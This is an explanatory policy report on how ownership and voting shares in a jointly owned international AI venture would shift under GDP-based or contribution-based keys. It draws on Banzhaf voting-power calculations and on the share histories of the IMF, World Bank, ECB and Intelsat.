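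| a = 0.5 | 48 / 31 / 21 | 8 / 12 / 18 | 5.0 |
| a = 0 (equal shares) | 33 / 33 / 33 | 5 / 13 / 29 | 4.4 |
| Founding shares | 30 / 45 / 25 | 5 / 18 / 22 | 4.7 |

Governments are unlikely to propose a power of 1.5 openly, but a key could have the same effect if it measured something that rises faster than income. Computing capacity might rise faster than income if rich countries buy proportionally more of it. The IMF uses a power of 0.95, which would give A 61.7% in year 20 instead of 63.0%.

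The last row shows what happens if nobody recalculates the shares. At founding, A had 30% of the income and got 30% of the profits, so its share was neutral. By year 20 A has 63% of the income and still gets 30% of the profits, so its share has become equalising. Recalculation would give A another $1.06 trillion a year, of which $630 billion would come from B and $430 billion from C. A's founding share is still generous by most standards, since it brings A $960 billion, while C gets $800 billion and has twelve times as many people. Enami and colleagues point out that a transfer can reduce inequality even when the rich get the larger part of it.

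One limit on the case for fixed shares is that they have an equalising effect only while the venture pays out more than it collects from its members. Suppose that in year 20 it distributes $3.2 trillion but calls for $4 trillion of new capital, and the founding shares apply to both. The members pay in a net $0.8 trillion, which takes 1.2% of A's income, 4.4% of B's and 5.4% of C's. During a building boom, a fixed key would therefore take the largest share of income from the members that had gained least from AI, and they would have to wait for later profits to make up for it.

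A fixed key also helps slow-growing states, which aren't always the poor ones. If the growth rates were swapped, so that C grew by 10% and A by 2%, C would produce 57% of output after twenty years and A only 15%, but A would still be about three times as rich per person. Founding shares would then raise A's income by 20% and C's by 4%, widening the gap.

The IMF has elements of both cases. Colodenco and colleagues calculate that if it applied its current formula strictly, China's quota would rise from 6.4% to 14.6% of the total, so the current shares hold down the quota of a country that is catching up. But the share of the poorest quarter of members would fall from 3.44% to 2.85%, since many of them have grown slowly. In an allocation the size of 2021's, those countries would receive nearly $4 billion less.

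Raising GDP to a power below one has a similar weakness. It favours members with small economies, even if they are small because they have few people. At founding, a power of 0.5 would raise A's share from 30% to 32% and cut B's from 45% to 39%, although A is much richer per person.

### Profits that earn more in the leading state

The neutrality result covers only the effect of receiving the money, not what members do with it afterwards. If A invests its dividends at home and earns more on them than C earns on its own, the next year's incomes diverge further.

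Suppose every member in the example receives profits worth 10% of its income each year and invests all of them, and that investments return 12% in A, 5% in B and 4% in C. A's growth rises by 1.2 percentage points, to 11.2%, while B's rises by 0.5 points and C's by 0.4. A's share then reaches 66% in year 20, compared with 63% without the reinvestment, and A gains its majority a year earlier. Reinvestment does amplify the divergence that was already happening, but the effect is fairly small for a venture that pays out a tenth of its members' income.

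Economists have studied the same mechanism among individuals. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) builds on work by Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, who link automation to wealth inequality through a gap in returns. The mechanism doesn't necessarily apply to states, because a government can invest abroad. If C's government put its dividends into A's companies and earned 12% like other investors there, the gap in returns would disappear.

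Whether C could do this depends on how freely capital moves. *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (2026) models a world in which capital flows less easily between geopolitical rivals. Only a few countries have the specialised capital and supply chains that AI investment needs. The barriers hurt countries that lag in AI the most, because they depend more on foreign capital and technology to catch up. Members of a joint venture would presumably be on good terms, so the problem would be less severe between them, but it would become serious if A restricted foreign ownership of its AI companies on security grounds.

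### Data centres, contracts and the choice between GDP and GNI

Under a GDP key, the location of a jointly owned venture's data centres affects how much of the venture each member owns. Suppose that at founding the venture earns $1 trillion a year, all of it in A, and pays out 30% to A, 45% to B and 25% to C. These earnings raise A's GDP from $3 trillion to $4 trillion. When the members next recalculate their shares, A's rises to 36.4%, while B's falls to 40.9% and C's to 22.7%. A gains $64 billion a year in profits because it hosts the data centres.

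On its own this happens only once, but it repeats if A can use its extra votes to bring more of the work home. A could pass half of the votes by year 10, three years early, if about $660 billion of annual output moved to it from B and C. That would be 4% of the three states' combined output, so ordinary contracts would not be enough, but a venture building most of the world's advanced AI might be that large.

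The plan that MacAskill published with Forethought would slow this loop by preventing a bare majority from making the most valuable decisions. The treaty would put half of the computing power in the United States and the other half in other founding states, so a simple majority could not change the split. Choosing which laboratory gets the development contract would be a major decision, which requires two thirds of the votes. In the example, A could not make such a decision alone until year 23.

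Intelsat, on which MacAskill based the plan, had a similar mix of roles. According to Forethought, its votes were based on members' use of the system, and COMSAT, a private company that the US government had set up, managed it for the first 15 years. Intelsat is therefore a precedent for one state's company running a jointly owned system while votes depend on economic activity, but it isn't evidence that COMSAT used its position to increase the American share.

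Basing the key on GNI would remove the advantage of hosting. The $1 trillion would count towards the members' incomes in the proportions 30/45/25, wherever the data centres stood, and their shares would stay the same. A GNI key would even slow A's rise slightly, because GNI includes the latest dividends, which the members divided according to older shares.

But GNI also counts the foreign profits of A's private companies. If those companies earned $300 billion in C in year 10, a GDP key would credit the profits to C and a GNI key would credit them to A. Under the GNI key, A's share would be 47.9% instead of 46.1%, and C's would be 16.3% instead of 18.1%. The better base for B and C therefore depends on whether A's main advantage is that it hosts the venture or that its companies own AI businesses abroad. If it's both, the members could use GDP and leave out the venture's own output, which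 would remove the hosting bonus without crediting A with its companies' profits in C.

The same issue arises if C's government buys shares in A's companies. The new factories and data centres raise A's GDP, while the dividends raise C's GNI but not its GDP. Under a GDP key, C's share of the venture would fall even as its income rose.

The IMF's formula is of limited help in choosing between GDP and national income. Its 1944 version included national income, whereas the present one uses GDP. Foreign dividends enter the present formula through openness, which adds a country's receipts from abroad to its payments, so a dividend counts for both the country that pays it and the one that receives it.

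### How a small rise in votes can bring control

A member's profits rise in proportion to its share, but its control jumps when it passes half of the votes. In the example, A's share of the votes rises from 49.5% in year 12 to 51.3% in year 13. With this small gain, A no longer needs an ally to pass anything.

The Banzhaf index is a common measure of voting power. To calculate it, one lists every combination of members that could pass a proposal and counts how often each member is critical, meaning that the proposal would fail without it. A member's index is its share of these critical positions. Under simple majority rule, A, B and C each start with a third of the power, because any two of them can pass a proposal. Their power stays equal for twelve years, even as A's votes rise from 30% to almost 50%. In year 13, A's index rises from 33% to 100%.

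A two-thirds rule postpones A's control by ten years, but power moves strangely in the meantime.

| Years | A's votes | Pairs or single members able to pass a proposal | Banzhaf index, A / B / C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 30–33% | A with B; B with C | 20 / 60 / 20 |
| 3–12 | 35–50% | A with B | 50 / 50 / 0 |
| 13–22 | 51–66% | A with B; A with C | 60 / 20 / 20 |
| 23 onwards | 68% or more | A alone | 100 / 0 / 0 |

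From year 3, C has over a fifth of the votes but no influence, because A and B can pass any proposal together and neither can pass one with only C's support. C regains influence in year 13, even though its share of the votes has fallen to 16%, because B has shrunk so much that A can now pass a proposal with either B or C.

Both oddities have happened in real institutions. Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, notes that Luxembourg's one vote in the Council of the European Communities could never change the outcome from 1958 to 1972. A proposal needed twelve votes, and the other five members had two or four each, so their votes could never add up to eleven, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would have mattered. Petróczy also reports a study which found that an amendment to the IMF's articles reduced the voting weight of 38 countries but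 increased their Banzhaf power.

With more members, a leader can become dominant well before it has half of the votes. Petróczy calculates that a member with 20% of the votes, facing 100 equal small members under majority rule, has a Banzhaf index of 74%. The small members' votes tend to cancel out, so the large member decides. But this calculation treats every combination of members as equally likely. If B and C were old allies who always voted together, A would have no power until year 13, and the index would not show this.

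The voting threshold matters as much as the shares. *Computing the Power Distribution in the IMF* (Kurz, 2016) found that members' Banzhaf power was rather sensitive to it. Petróczy estimates that a threshold of 58% or 59% would match power to votes most closely on the IMF's Board of Governors. The actual thresholds are 50% for most decisions and 85% for some important ones.

A high threshold protects smaller members for longer, but recalculation can remove that protection as abruptly as it gives A control. If the venture required 85% of votes to pass a decision, C could block any decision at founding, but would lose this veto in year 15, when its share fell from 15.3% to 14.7%. The United States could lose its veto at the IMF in the same way. It has 16.5% of the votes there, and Colodenco and colleagues calculate that strictly applying the formula would cut this to 13.99%. The United States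 would lose about a seventh of its votes and could no longer block a major decision alone.

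## How would a key based on contributions move?

A contribution key moves ownership towards the members that pay when the venture calls for capital. It can move faster than a GDP key, because a single capital call may change shares more than ten years of economic growth would. A member that cannot pay loses part of its percentage each time. Whether it also loses wealth depends on the price of the new shares.

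### Why the venture would keep asking for money

If the founders paid only once, their contribution shares would never change. But an AI venture would almost certainly need more money from them, because each generation of models has cost far more than the last. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced plans to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years, though that would pay for much more than one training run. In a plan published by Forethought, MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if computing power keeps growing as it has.

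OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, so a trillion-dollar training run in 2030 would mean that costs had grown about 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, each year's run costs about twice as much as all earlier runs combined. A member could pay its full share for years, miss one payment, and end up having funded only a small fraction of the total.

The trillion-dollar figure is an extrapolation, and costs may well grow more slowly. If they grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, the largest run in 2030 would cost about $110 billion. Each run would still cost more than all earlier runs combined, so a member that missed a call would face much the same problem.

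MacAskill wants his project to fund runs three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. He concedes that governments might find it politically difficult to put $1 trillion into one project, let alone $10 trillion. If the countries in good standing, which hold 10%, paid nothing and the other owners covered a $1 trillion run in proportion to their equity, the United States would owe $578 billion and the eight smaller founders together would owe $167 billion. Split equally, that is about $21 billion each, or roughly 8% of New Zealand's annual output, so even some rich founders could struggle to pay.

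### What a missed payment does to shares

When a venture issues new shares, any member that buys none of them ends up with a smaller percentage, which is called dilution. The usual protection is a pre-emptive right, which lets each member buy enough of any new issue to keep its percentage. *How Western states keep the lead in the World Bank* (Vestergaard and Wade, 2025) explains that the World Bank's founding treaty gives every member this right but does not require any member to use it.

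For example, members A, B and C from the previous section hold 100 shares, split 30/45/25, and the venture issues 200 more. The right entitles C to 50 of the new shares, but C can afford only 10, and A buys the other 40.

| | Member A | Member B | Member C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares before | 30 | 45 | 25 |
| New shares it may buy | 60 | 90 | 50 |
| New shares it buys | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Shares after | 130 | 135 | 35 |
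| Percentage after | 43.3% | 45% | 11.7% |

B pays in full and keeps its 45%. C has the same pre-emptive right but loses more than half its percentage, because the right protects only members that can pay.

If the venture tripled its shares twice more, and C could again afford only a fifth of its entitlement each time, C would fall to 5.4% and then 2.5%. A would pass half of the votes at the third call, with 52.5%. This could take only three years if the calls came annually, even if no member's economy grew, whereas under the GDP key A needed thirteen years of 10% growth.

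The same right also makes it harder to recalculate shares on purpose. Vestergaard and Wade point out that a World Bank member facing a cut in its percentage can insist on buying enough new shares to avoid it. They think this is one of the main reasons the Bank's shareholding reviews have changed percentages so little. A contribution key with pre-emptive rights therefore lets shares move when a member runs out of money, but any member that can afford new shares can block a deliberate cut in its percentage.

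### Losing a percentage without losing wealth

Suppose each old share was worth 10 before the call, so the whole venture was worth 1,000 and C's 25 shares were worth 250.

If the new shares sell at 1, the venture raises 200 and is then worth 1,200. With 300 shares in existence, each is worth 4. C's 35 shares are worth 140, or 130 after subtracting the 10 it paid, so C has lost 120. B neither gains nor loses, and A gains the 120 that C lost.

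If the new shares sell at 10, the venture raises 2,000 and is then worth 3,000, so every share is still worth 10. C pays 100 for its 10 new shares and ends up with 35 shares worth 350. Subtracting the 100 it paid leaves 250, the same as before. Its percentage still falls to 11.7%, so it loses influence over decisions but no wealth.

A fair price also protects C's percentage if the venture needs a fixed amount of money, because the venture issues far fewer new shares. To raise 200 at a price of 10, it issues only 20. C spends the same 10 as in the cheap issue, gets one share instead of ten, and then holds 26 of 120 shares, or 21.7%.

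The simplest contribution key divides the total each member has paid by the total paid by all members. If the founders originally paid 1 per share, this key gives the same result as the cheap issue. C has paid 25 and then 10, which is 35 out of 300, or 11.7%. The key counts late and early payments equally, even though the venture may have become more valuable since the founders took the risk that it would fail. A treaty whose only rule is "shares follow contributions" may therefore transfer a great deal of wealth to whoever pays last.

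Companies often sell new shares to their owners at a discount, and owners without cash can usually sell their right to buy them. In the cheap issue, a right to pay 1 for a share worth 4 is worth 3. C has 40 rights it can't use, so it could sell them to A for 120 and recover its whole loss. C would still end up with 11.7% of the venture.

All of this assumes the members know what the old shares are worth. The shares have no market, so the members would have to agree on a valuation, and A has a reason to argue for a low one whenever it expects to buy C's part. If A also hosts the laboratory, it probably knows more than C about how good the next model will be.

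### What the World Bank charges

The International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), the World Bank's main lending arm, normally sells new shares at a fixed face value. Its founding treaty set that value at $100,000 in 1944 dollars, which the bank now counts as $120,635. The 2018 capital increase fits that price. Vestergaard and Wade's totals imply 498,443 new shares, and IBRD valued the increase at up to $60.1 billion, or about $120,600 a share.

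Members had to pay only an eighth of this in cash, an average of about $15,000 a share. The other $52.6 billion is callable capital, which members promise to supply if the bank cannot meet its debts.

IBRD's *Management’s Discussion & Analysis and Condensed Quarterly Financial Statements* (2026) gives the bank's equity as $72.3 billion on 31 March 2026, although members had paid in only $23.5 billion. Much of the difference is income that the bank has kept over the decades. Equity would be $26,000 per share even if members had taken up every new share. A government that bought shares in early 2026 therefore paid a little over half of book value, though it also took on the risk that the bank would call for the rest of the face value.

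This does little harm at the World Bank, where a low share price mostly shifts votes because members receive no dividends and cannot sell their shares. Shares in an AI venture would carry a claim on profits, so the same rule would also shift money. If the venture became ten times as valuable and still sold shares at the founding price, the effect on its members would be the same as in the cheap issue above.

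Callable capital is less useful to an AI venture than to a bank. IBRD can borrow against its members' promises and lend the money to governments that repay it. An AI venture would spend the money on chips and electricity for training, and nobody would repay it if the model performed poorly. The venture could still borrow part of the cost with members as guarantors. That would make the first payment easier for C but leave it with a large bill if the venture failed.

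### Members that pay late

The World Bank (2018) announced that members had endorsed $7.5 billion of new cash for IBRD and $5.5 billion for the International Finance Corporation, which invests in private companies. In May 2023 IBRD's board extended the period for buying shares, and it eventually ended in October 2025. In January 2026 IBRD's governors offered the unsold shares again to members that had not completed their purchases, with a deadline of 16 April. By that date IBRD had received $7.2 billion of the $7.5 billion.

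After seven and a half years, 4% of the money was still missing. The shortfall is small for the bank but could matter a good deal to the members responsible for it. The Development Committee's *Report to Governors at the Spring Meetings on the 2025 Shareholding Review* (2026), prepared for the ministers who advise the Bank's governors, records concerns that tight budgets, competing priorities and a complicated process might stop some countries from subscribing. In *Statement by Scott Bessent* (2026), the American Treasury secretary called on governors to help low-income countries and small states take up their shares, and on the Bank's managers to reduce the paperwork.

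The amounts were not large. Low-income countries have about 2% of IBRD's votes, according to the Development Committee. If they had to supply 2% of the cash, the 25 countries would owe $150 million in total, an average of $6 million each over several years. Paperwork and politics probably explain missed payments of that size as much as poverty does.

An earlier increase, in 2010, supports this. Members agreed to give developing and transition countries 47.19% of the votes, but by 2018 those countries had only 46.9%. The 0.29-point gap was about a tenth of what the group had gained in 2010. Vestergaard and Wade attribute most of it to countries that failed to buy the shares set aside for them, often because their parliaments had not approved the purchase. The Bank's policy is to protect its smallest poor members from dilution, but Vestergaard and Wade note that many of them struggle to pay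 for the extra shares this requires.

A member can benefit from shares that others leave. In the 2018 agreement, China received about 97% of the unsubscribed shares, and its voting power rose from 4.45% to 5.71%. China did roughly what A does in the example, but the effect was different because China had far fewer votes than its economy justified, and the extra shares narrowed that gap. In 2026 IBRD used a rule more favorable to C, offering the leftover shares to late payers instead of to the members with the most money.

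Rich countries pay late too. Business Recorder's *Awaiting US cash, EBRD gives funders till end of the year* reports that the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) extended the deadline for paying into a capital increase that its board had approved in 2023. Just over 60% of its 75 shareholders had paid or begun to pay. The United States, the largest shareholder with 10%, had not.

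The American government needs Congress to provide the money, often a year at a time. The Bretton Woods Committee's *The President's FY27 Budget Request and the International Financial Institutions* lists $87.5 million for the EBRD shares and $54.6 million for the sixth instalment of an increase at the African Development Bank. An AI company planning a training run could hardly wait years for its funding. A contribution key with short deadlines would therefore favour governments that can pay quickly, such as those with large sovereign wealth funds, over equally rich ones that need a legislature's approval.

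The development banks are an imperfect guide to how governments would treat an AI venture. Vestergaard and Wade note that shares in the World Bank do not entitle a country to larger loans, whereas shares in the IMF affect how much a member can borrow. Governments therefore have little to lose by delaying their World Bank subscriptions, and they would presumably try harder for shares that paid a profit. But a $1 trillion call would be more than 130 times as large as IBRD's $7.5 billion. Low-income countries that together held 2% of the venture would owe $20 billion, an average of $800 million each, and good paperwork would not make that affordable.

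### Paying in chips, power and people

MacAskill's draft treaty lets members contribute "financing and/or in-kind services or products", so a member short of cash could still contribute. A contribution key would have to convert each of these into a number of shares, and the draft has no rule for setting the conversion rate.

AI could change the relevant prices within a few years. Suppose C supplies a gigawatt of electricity for a year, worth $438 million at $50 per megawatt-hour, and B supplies chips that cost the same. Three years later, both make the same delivery. Electricity now costs twice as much because data centres have bid up the price, and the price of a given amount of computing has fallen by 30% a year. C's electricity is now worth $876 million and B's chips $150 million. B and C would get equal numbers of shares for these deliveries at founding prices, but C would get 85% of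 the shares at current prices.

The members would have to decide in advance which prices to use. Fixed prices are predictable, and ITER, the fusion project, uses them. Its members supply most of the reactor as finished components, and they agreed beforehand how much credit each component would receive. A member whose magnets cost twice as much as expected gets no extra credit. Fixed prices suit a project whose shares barely change, but they would be risky where some inputs become scarce and others nearly free. For example, C would have little reason to keep selling electricity to the venture at half the market price.

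Current prices avoid this problem for chips and electricity, but many other contributions have no market price. The medical records of C's 600 million people, for example, might be valuable for training, but they aren't traded on any exchange. MacAskill suggests that governments could speed up construction by waiving environmental restrictions or changing zoning rules, which might save the venture a year and cost the treasury nothing. He also wants the project to have priority for the best chips. A supplier that gives the venture this priority contributes something valuable even if it charges full price.

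Staff contributions are also hard to value. If A lends researchers who earn $1 million a year and C lends equally good ones who earn $50,000, crediting salaries gives A twenty times as much credit for the same work. Crediting hours treats them alike, but it would reward members for sending people the venture no longer needs if AI takes over most of the research.

If the members set these prices by vote, large shareholders have an advantage. A and B together hold 75% of the founding votes, and both would own more of the venture if they set low prices on C's power and data. An outside valuer could reduce that risk, but would have to price goods that nobody has traded before. Contributions in kind could let C keep its share without cash, but how much it keeps would depend heavily on who sets the prices.

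### Shares that anyone may buy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed dropping the treaty key. In his open global investment model, one or more ordinary companies develop AGI, and people, funds and governments around the world buy their shares. Governments regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. He thinks laws protecting private property have a longer record than any new institution, and that powerful foreigners who own shares would have a reason to defend those laws.

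Ownership in this model depends entirely on money. Having a market price for shares also solves much of the valuation problem, because if the company sells new shares near that price, a government that can't buy any will own a smaller percentage of the company but won't lose wealth. Bostrom suggests limiting what any one foreign country and its citizens may own, perhaps to 20%.

Votes need not be proportional to the money each member puts in. In one illustration, Bostrom describes classes of shares that carry one, ten or 1,000 votes each, with the 1,000-vote shares going to founders and other key parties. If 1% of the shares had 1,000 votes each and the other 99% had one, the holders of that 1% would cast 91% of the votes. A government that bought a tenth of the company in one-vote shares would have less than 1% of the votes.

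Bostrom argues that his model is fairer than it looks. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone owns the same amount, to 1, where one person owns everything. He estimates it at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for stock ownership worldwide. It would be about 0.96 if the United States alone owned the AGI project and every American had an equal stake. By that measure, selling shares to the world would spread ownership slightly more equally than American nationalisation would.

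That comparison depends on investors spreading their AI shares as they spread their other stocks, and it has little bearing on a venture owned by many states. If every citizen had an equal stake in their country's portion, a worldwide GDP key would probably be much more equal than either, because average incomes differ less between countries than stock ownership does between people. Bostrom answers that such a project may never happen. He accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence under his model, but expects them to have even less under an American state project or a privately held company. Charities and sovereign wealth funds could also buy shares on their behalf.

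MacAskill's plan puts only 23% of the equity on sale and reserves votes for countries. This limits both how far purchases can shift ownership and how much money the sale can raise. To get $1 trillion for the whole 23%, the project would have to persuade buyers that it was worth about $4.3 trillion. If it was always worth ten times the cost of its next training run, each run would use up about 10% of the equity, so the 23% would pay for little more than two runs. After that, the project would have to rely on profits or loans, ask its existing owners for more money, or renegotiate the founders' percentages.

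### Is ability to pay a fair basis?

The practical argument for basing shares on contributions is that the venture needs a lot of money. If A got no extra shares for covering C's part of a call, it would have less reason to cover it, and the venture might have to train a smaller model or miss the run. Members also risk their money on a run that may fail, and a larger share compensates them for that risk. Payment is voluntary, and nobody has to estimate the size of each member's economy.

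The main objection is that AI itself may determine who can pay. In the previous section's example, after twenty years of unequal growth, a call for funds based on the founding percentages takes roughly four times as large a fraction of B's and C's incomes as of A's. C might be as willing to take risks as A and still be the one that has to drop out.

A could then use its gains from AI to buy more of the venture. If some of those gains came from the venture's models, C would have helped finance the growth that let A buy C's share.

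How serious this is depends on the share price. At a fair price, A's additional profits are a return on money A supplied, and C can invest its own money elsewhere. At the founding price, A also takes part of what C had already built up. But even a fair price does not protect C's votes. A member that drops out of three calls has almost no say in what the venture builds, even if every share it missed was fairly priced.

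## What has happened to founding shares in existing international bodies?

Founding shares change regularly in bodies that recalculate them by rule, without a vote, as the European Central Bank (ECB) does and the satellite organisation Intelsat did after 1973. They change much less where members must approve each new set of shares, because the members whose shares would fall usually have enough votes to refuse. The IMF and the World Bank hold regular reviews, but these often end without any change.

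| | How often | Who must agree before shares change | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB | Every five years | Nobody, once the treaty is in force | 26 of 27 shares changed in 2024 |
| IMF | Review at least every five years | Members with 85% of the votes | No shares changed in the 2023 review |
| World Bank | Review every five years | Members with 75% of the votes, or 85% to amend the treaty | No change in the 2020 or 2025 review |
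| Intelsat from 1973 | Every year | Nobody, once the treaty was in force | The US share fell to 19% by 1996 |

### Recalculation without a vote at the European Central Bank

The national central banks of the European Union own the European Central Bank. Its statute, which is part of the EU treaties, bases their shares half on population and half on GDP, and requires the shares to be recalculated every five years. The European Commission supplies the figures. The Governing Council, where the euro area's central bank governors sit, formally adopts the new shares but doesn't negotiate them.

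The ECB reported that in January 2024, 17 national central banks' shares of its capital rose, nine fell and Latvia's stayed the same. Italy's fell the most, from 13.82% to 13.10%, a loss of about €78 million in subscribed capital. Central banks with falling shares transfer capital to those with rising shares, so the total stays at €10.8 billion. The transfers came to about €134 million, or 1.24% of the total.

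Euro area central banks whose shares rise also pay for their larger part of the ECB's accumulated reserves, and the money goes to those whose shares fall. Italy therefore lost some of its claim on future profits but kept the value it had built up from past ones.

The ECB's shares will keep being recalculated unless all 27 EU governments agree to amend the treaty. At the IMF, shares change only if members with 85% of the votes agree.

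An automatic rule also applies the data without case-by-case adjustment. Ireland's share jumped in 2024 largely because of multinationals' profits, and no other member could block the increase on the grounds that GDP overstated Irish incomes.

Governments may tolerate this because the ECB's capital shares have little effect on who controls the bank. Each governor has one vote on interest rates, and governors take turns voting. They rotate in two groups, based on the size of their countries' economies and financial sectors. The 2024 update left both groups unchanged, so Italy's smaller share did not reduce its influence over monetary policy.

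### Why the IMF's formula rarely changes its shares

The IMF's current formula dates from 2008 and gives GDP a weight of one half. The IMF raises each country's combined figure to the power of 0.95, but this narrows the gaps between shares only slightly. A country whose combined figure is 20 times another's still gets a share 17 times as large.

The calculated shares only guide negotiations. Colodenco and colleagues explain that members normally apply the formula only to newly created quotas. The IMF's founding treaty also forbids changing a member's quota without that member's consent. To reduce a country's share without its consent, the others therefore have to increase their own quotas, which takes 85% of the votes.

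As a result, the shares lag far behind changes in the world economy. Emerging and developing economies produced 35% of world GDP at purchasing power parity in the 1980s and produce about 60% now, but they have only 40% of the votes. Japan has slightly more votes than China (6.14% against 6.08%), although it has 3.5% of world GDP and China has more than 18%. If every emerging and developing country voted for a reform, it would still need three quarters of the advanced economies' votes, and the United States could block it alone with its share of about 16.5%.

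Strictly applying the formula would end the American veto and reduce the poorest countries' shares. It would also take votes from sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and Central Asia, where economies have grown slowly. China's vote would more than double, to 13.84%, according to Colodenco and colleagues. It would therefore be hard to win the required 85% of votes for a strict recalculation, even with American support.

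Members have sometimes agreed on smaller changes. In 2010 they doubled total quotas and moved about six percentage points of quota share to fast-growing economies. China's quota rose from 4.0% to 6.4% of the total, and the US share of votes stayed above 15%. But the changes took effect only in January 2016, because the US Congress took five years to approve them.

In December 2023 the IMF's governors approved another quota increase, of 50%. This time they divided it in proportion to existing quotas, so no member's share changed. Nine of the IMF's sixteen reviews have raised quotas. Colodenco and colleagues call an increase without redistribution unprecedented in recent history.

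China's gain was probably at least as large an obstacle to dividing the increase by the formula as the threat to the American veto. If the members had divided the whole increase that way, each member's share would have moved a third of the way towards its calculated share, because the new quotas would have made up a third of the enlarged total. China would have had about 8.7% of the votes and the United States about 15.7%, still enough for a veto. A second increase of the same kind would have left the United States with 15.1%. It would have fallen below 15% only after a third such increase, which it could have vetoed.

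### The Diriyah Principles

When the 2023 review ended, members asked the IMF's Executive Board to develop options by June 2025 for realigning shares, including a possible new formula. In April 2025, they settled for a more modest first step, a set of general principles. The IMF (2026) published these in April 2026 as the *Diriyah Guiding Principles on IMF Quota and Governance Reforms*.

Under the principles, shares should better reflect members' positions in the world economy, and the poorest members should keep theirs. Reviews should also avoid "excessive change—whether increases or decreases" in any one member's share, but the principles set no numerical limit. If the limit were one percentage point per review, China would need eight reviews, or about forty years, to reach the vote share that the current formula implies.

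The principles also retain a test from 2008, that a quota formula should produce results "broadly acceptable to the membership". The IMF's members therefore judge a formula by the shares it produces, whereas the ECB's members agreed on a formula and accept whatever shares result.

Colodenco and colleagues design their own proposals in the same way. They count a reform as politically feasible only if the United States and the euro area keep their vetoes and China doesn't gain one, and then look for weights that meet those conditions. One version raises the weight of GDP from 50% to 85%. This might well be an improvement, but it would still be a negotiated settlement that members would have to reopen if AI changed their economies again.

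As of April 2026, IMF members had agreed to work on a new formula but still disagreed about whether the 2008 one met their own criteria. The principles meant to guide the seventeenth review include neither a new formula nor target shares. Under the IMF's five-year limit, that review has to finish by December 2028.

### Two World Bank reviews that changed nothing

The World Bank has reviewed its shares every five years since 2010. Since 2015 it has compared them with a "dynamic formula", which gives 80% weight to GDP and 20% to contributions to the International Development Association (IDA), the Bank's fund for poor countries. A government can therefore raise its calculated share by giving more to IDA. The formula also narrows the gap between large and small members.

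The 2025 review found that no member of the Bank's main lending arm, IBRD, had exactly the share the formula implied. According to the Development Committee, 45 countries had smaller shares than that and 144 had larger ones. The Bank's directors looked at seventeen possible adjustments. Some would have issued new shares to under-represented members, others would have protected developing countries from dilution, and one would have increased the votes given equally to every member.

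None of these had enough support. Issuing new shares requires 75% of the votes, and the 45 under-represented countries hold only 47.5% of the shares. Votes differ slightly from shares, but even if all 45 had voted in favour, they would have needed more than half of the over-represented side to join them. Increasing the equal votes requires amending the Bank's treaty, which takes 85% of the votes.

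Members raised that threshold from 80% to 85% in 1989, so that the American share could fall below 20% without ending the American veto. A high threshold in a founding treaty therefore does not guarantee that a leading state will eventually lose control, because members can later raise it.

The Bank protects its smallest poor members from dilution, so over-represented countries that are richer or larger have to lose share instead, and they have the most votes to resist the change.

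Even the largest proposals were modest. IBRD will have roughly 2.8 million shares if members take up all those offered in its 2018 capital increase. One proposal would have issued another 250,000 and divided them among all members according to the formula. The new shares would have made up about 8% of the enlarged total, so they would have closed about 8% of the gap between each member's actual and calculated share. At that rate, five reviews would have closed about a third of the gap, even if no economy had grown in the meantime.

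Even after a successful vote, members can use pre-emptive rights to buy enough new shares to keep their percentages. Suppose the Bank issues 30,000 shares for the under-represented members, but the over-represented members, which hold 52.5% of the Bank, use their rights. They can claim 15,750 of the new shares, which leaves 14,250 for the under-represented members, who still hold 47.5% of the Bank. The percentages change only if the members whose percentages would fall agree not to buy.

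The 2025 review never got that far, so these rights didn't directly cause its failure. They probably affected it earlier, because a government has little reason to put political effort into winning a vote if the losers can undo the result by paying.

The 2020 review ended the same way. In 2025 the directors did agree on some steps to give borrowing countries more voice, including a working group on low-income countries and five more places in a programme that brings their officials to Washington. The next review is due in 2030.

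Members did agree to change the Bank's shares in 2010 and 2018, however, when they were also increasing its capital. Rising economies could offer money in return for votes. But a need for money isn't always enough to change shares. In 2023, the IMF's members agreed to enlarge its quotas without giving anyone a larger share.

### Intelsat's temporary terms

Intelsat is the closest precedent for an AI venture, because its members jointly owned a commercial technology and earned a return on it. Its founders signed temporary terms in 1964 that gave the United States a majority. Forethought puts the American share at 60.1% and says it could never fall below 50.5%, but these figures are inconsistent. New members could take up to 17% of the organisation, with the founders' shares shrinking in proportion, which would have reduced a 60.1% share to 49.9%.

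The annex to the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists the American share as 61.0%. Forethought probably swapped two digits, since 61.0% gives a minimum of 50.6%, close to Forethought's figure, and the 19 founding shares add up to exactly 100%. Britain had the next largest share, 8.4%, followed by France and West Germany with 6.1% each.

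These shares were based on estimates of each country's international telephone traffic. They determined votes, ownership and each member's part of an expected $200 million in costs. Members didn't have to contribute to costs above that amount. If one declined, the others could pay its part and increase their shares accordingly, as in the contribution key of the previous section.

The United States could pass ordinary decisions alone. For budgets, large contracts, launches and other important matters, it needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes. If the members couldn't agree on certain urgent matters within sixty days, 8.5% was enough.

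In return for these favourable terms, the United States promised to renegotiate. The agreement required a report on permanent arrangements by January 1969, followed by a conference within three months. It also required those arrangements to protect members' investments and give every member a chance to influence general policy.

The members aimed to have permanent terms in force by 1 January 1970. Japan and Australia proposed a compromise in 1970, delegates agreed on a text in May 1971, and the terms took effect in February 1973, three years late.

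Until then the temporary terms stayed in force, which favoured the United States. The new terms needed approval from two thirds of the member states, which together had to hold two thirds of the shares, according to a note in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981). The United States held more than half of the shares, so it could have blocked the new terms and kept its majority by refusing to sign.

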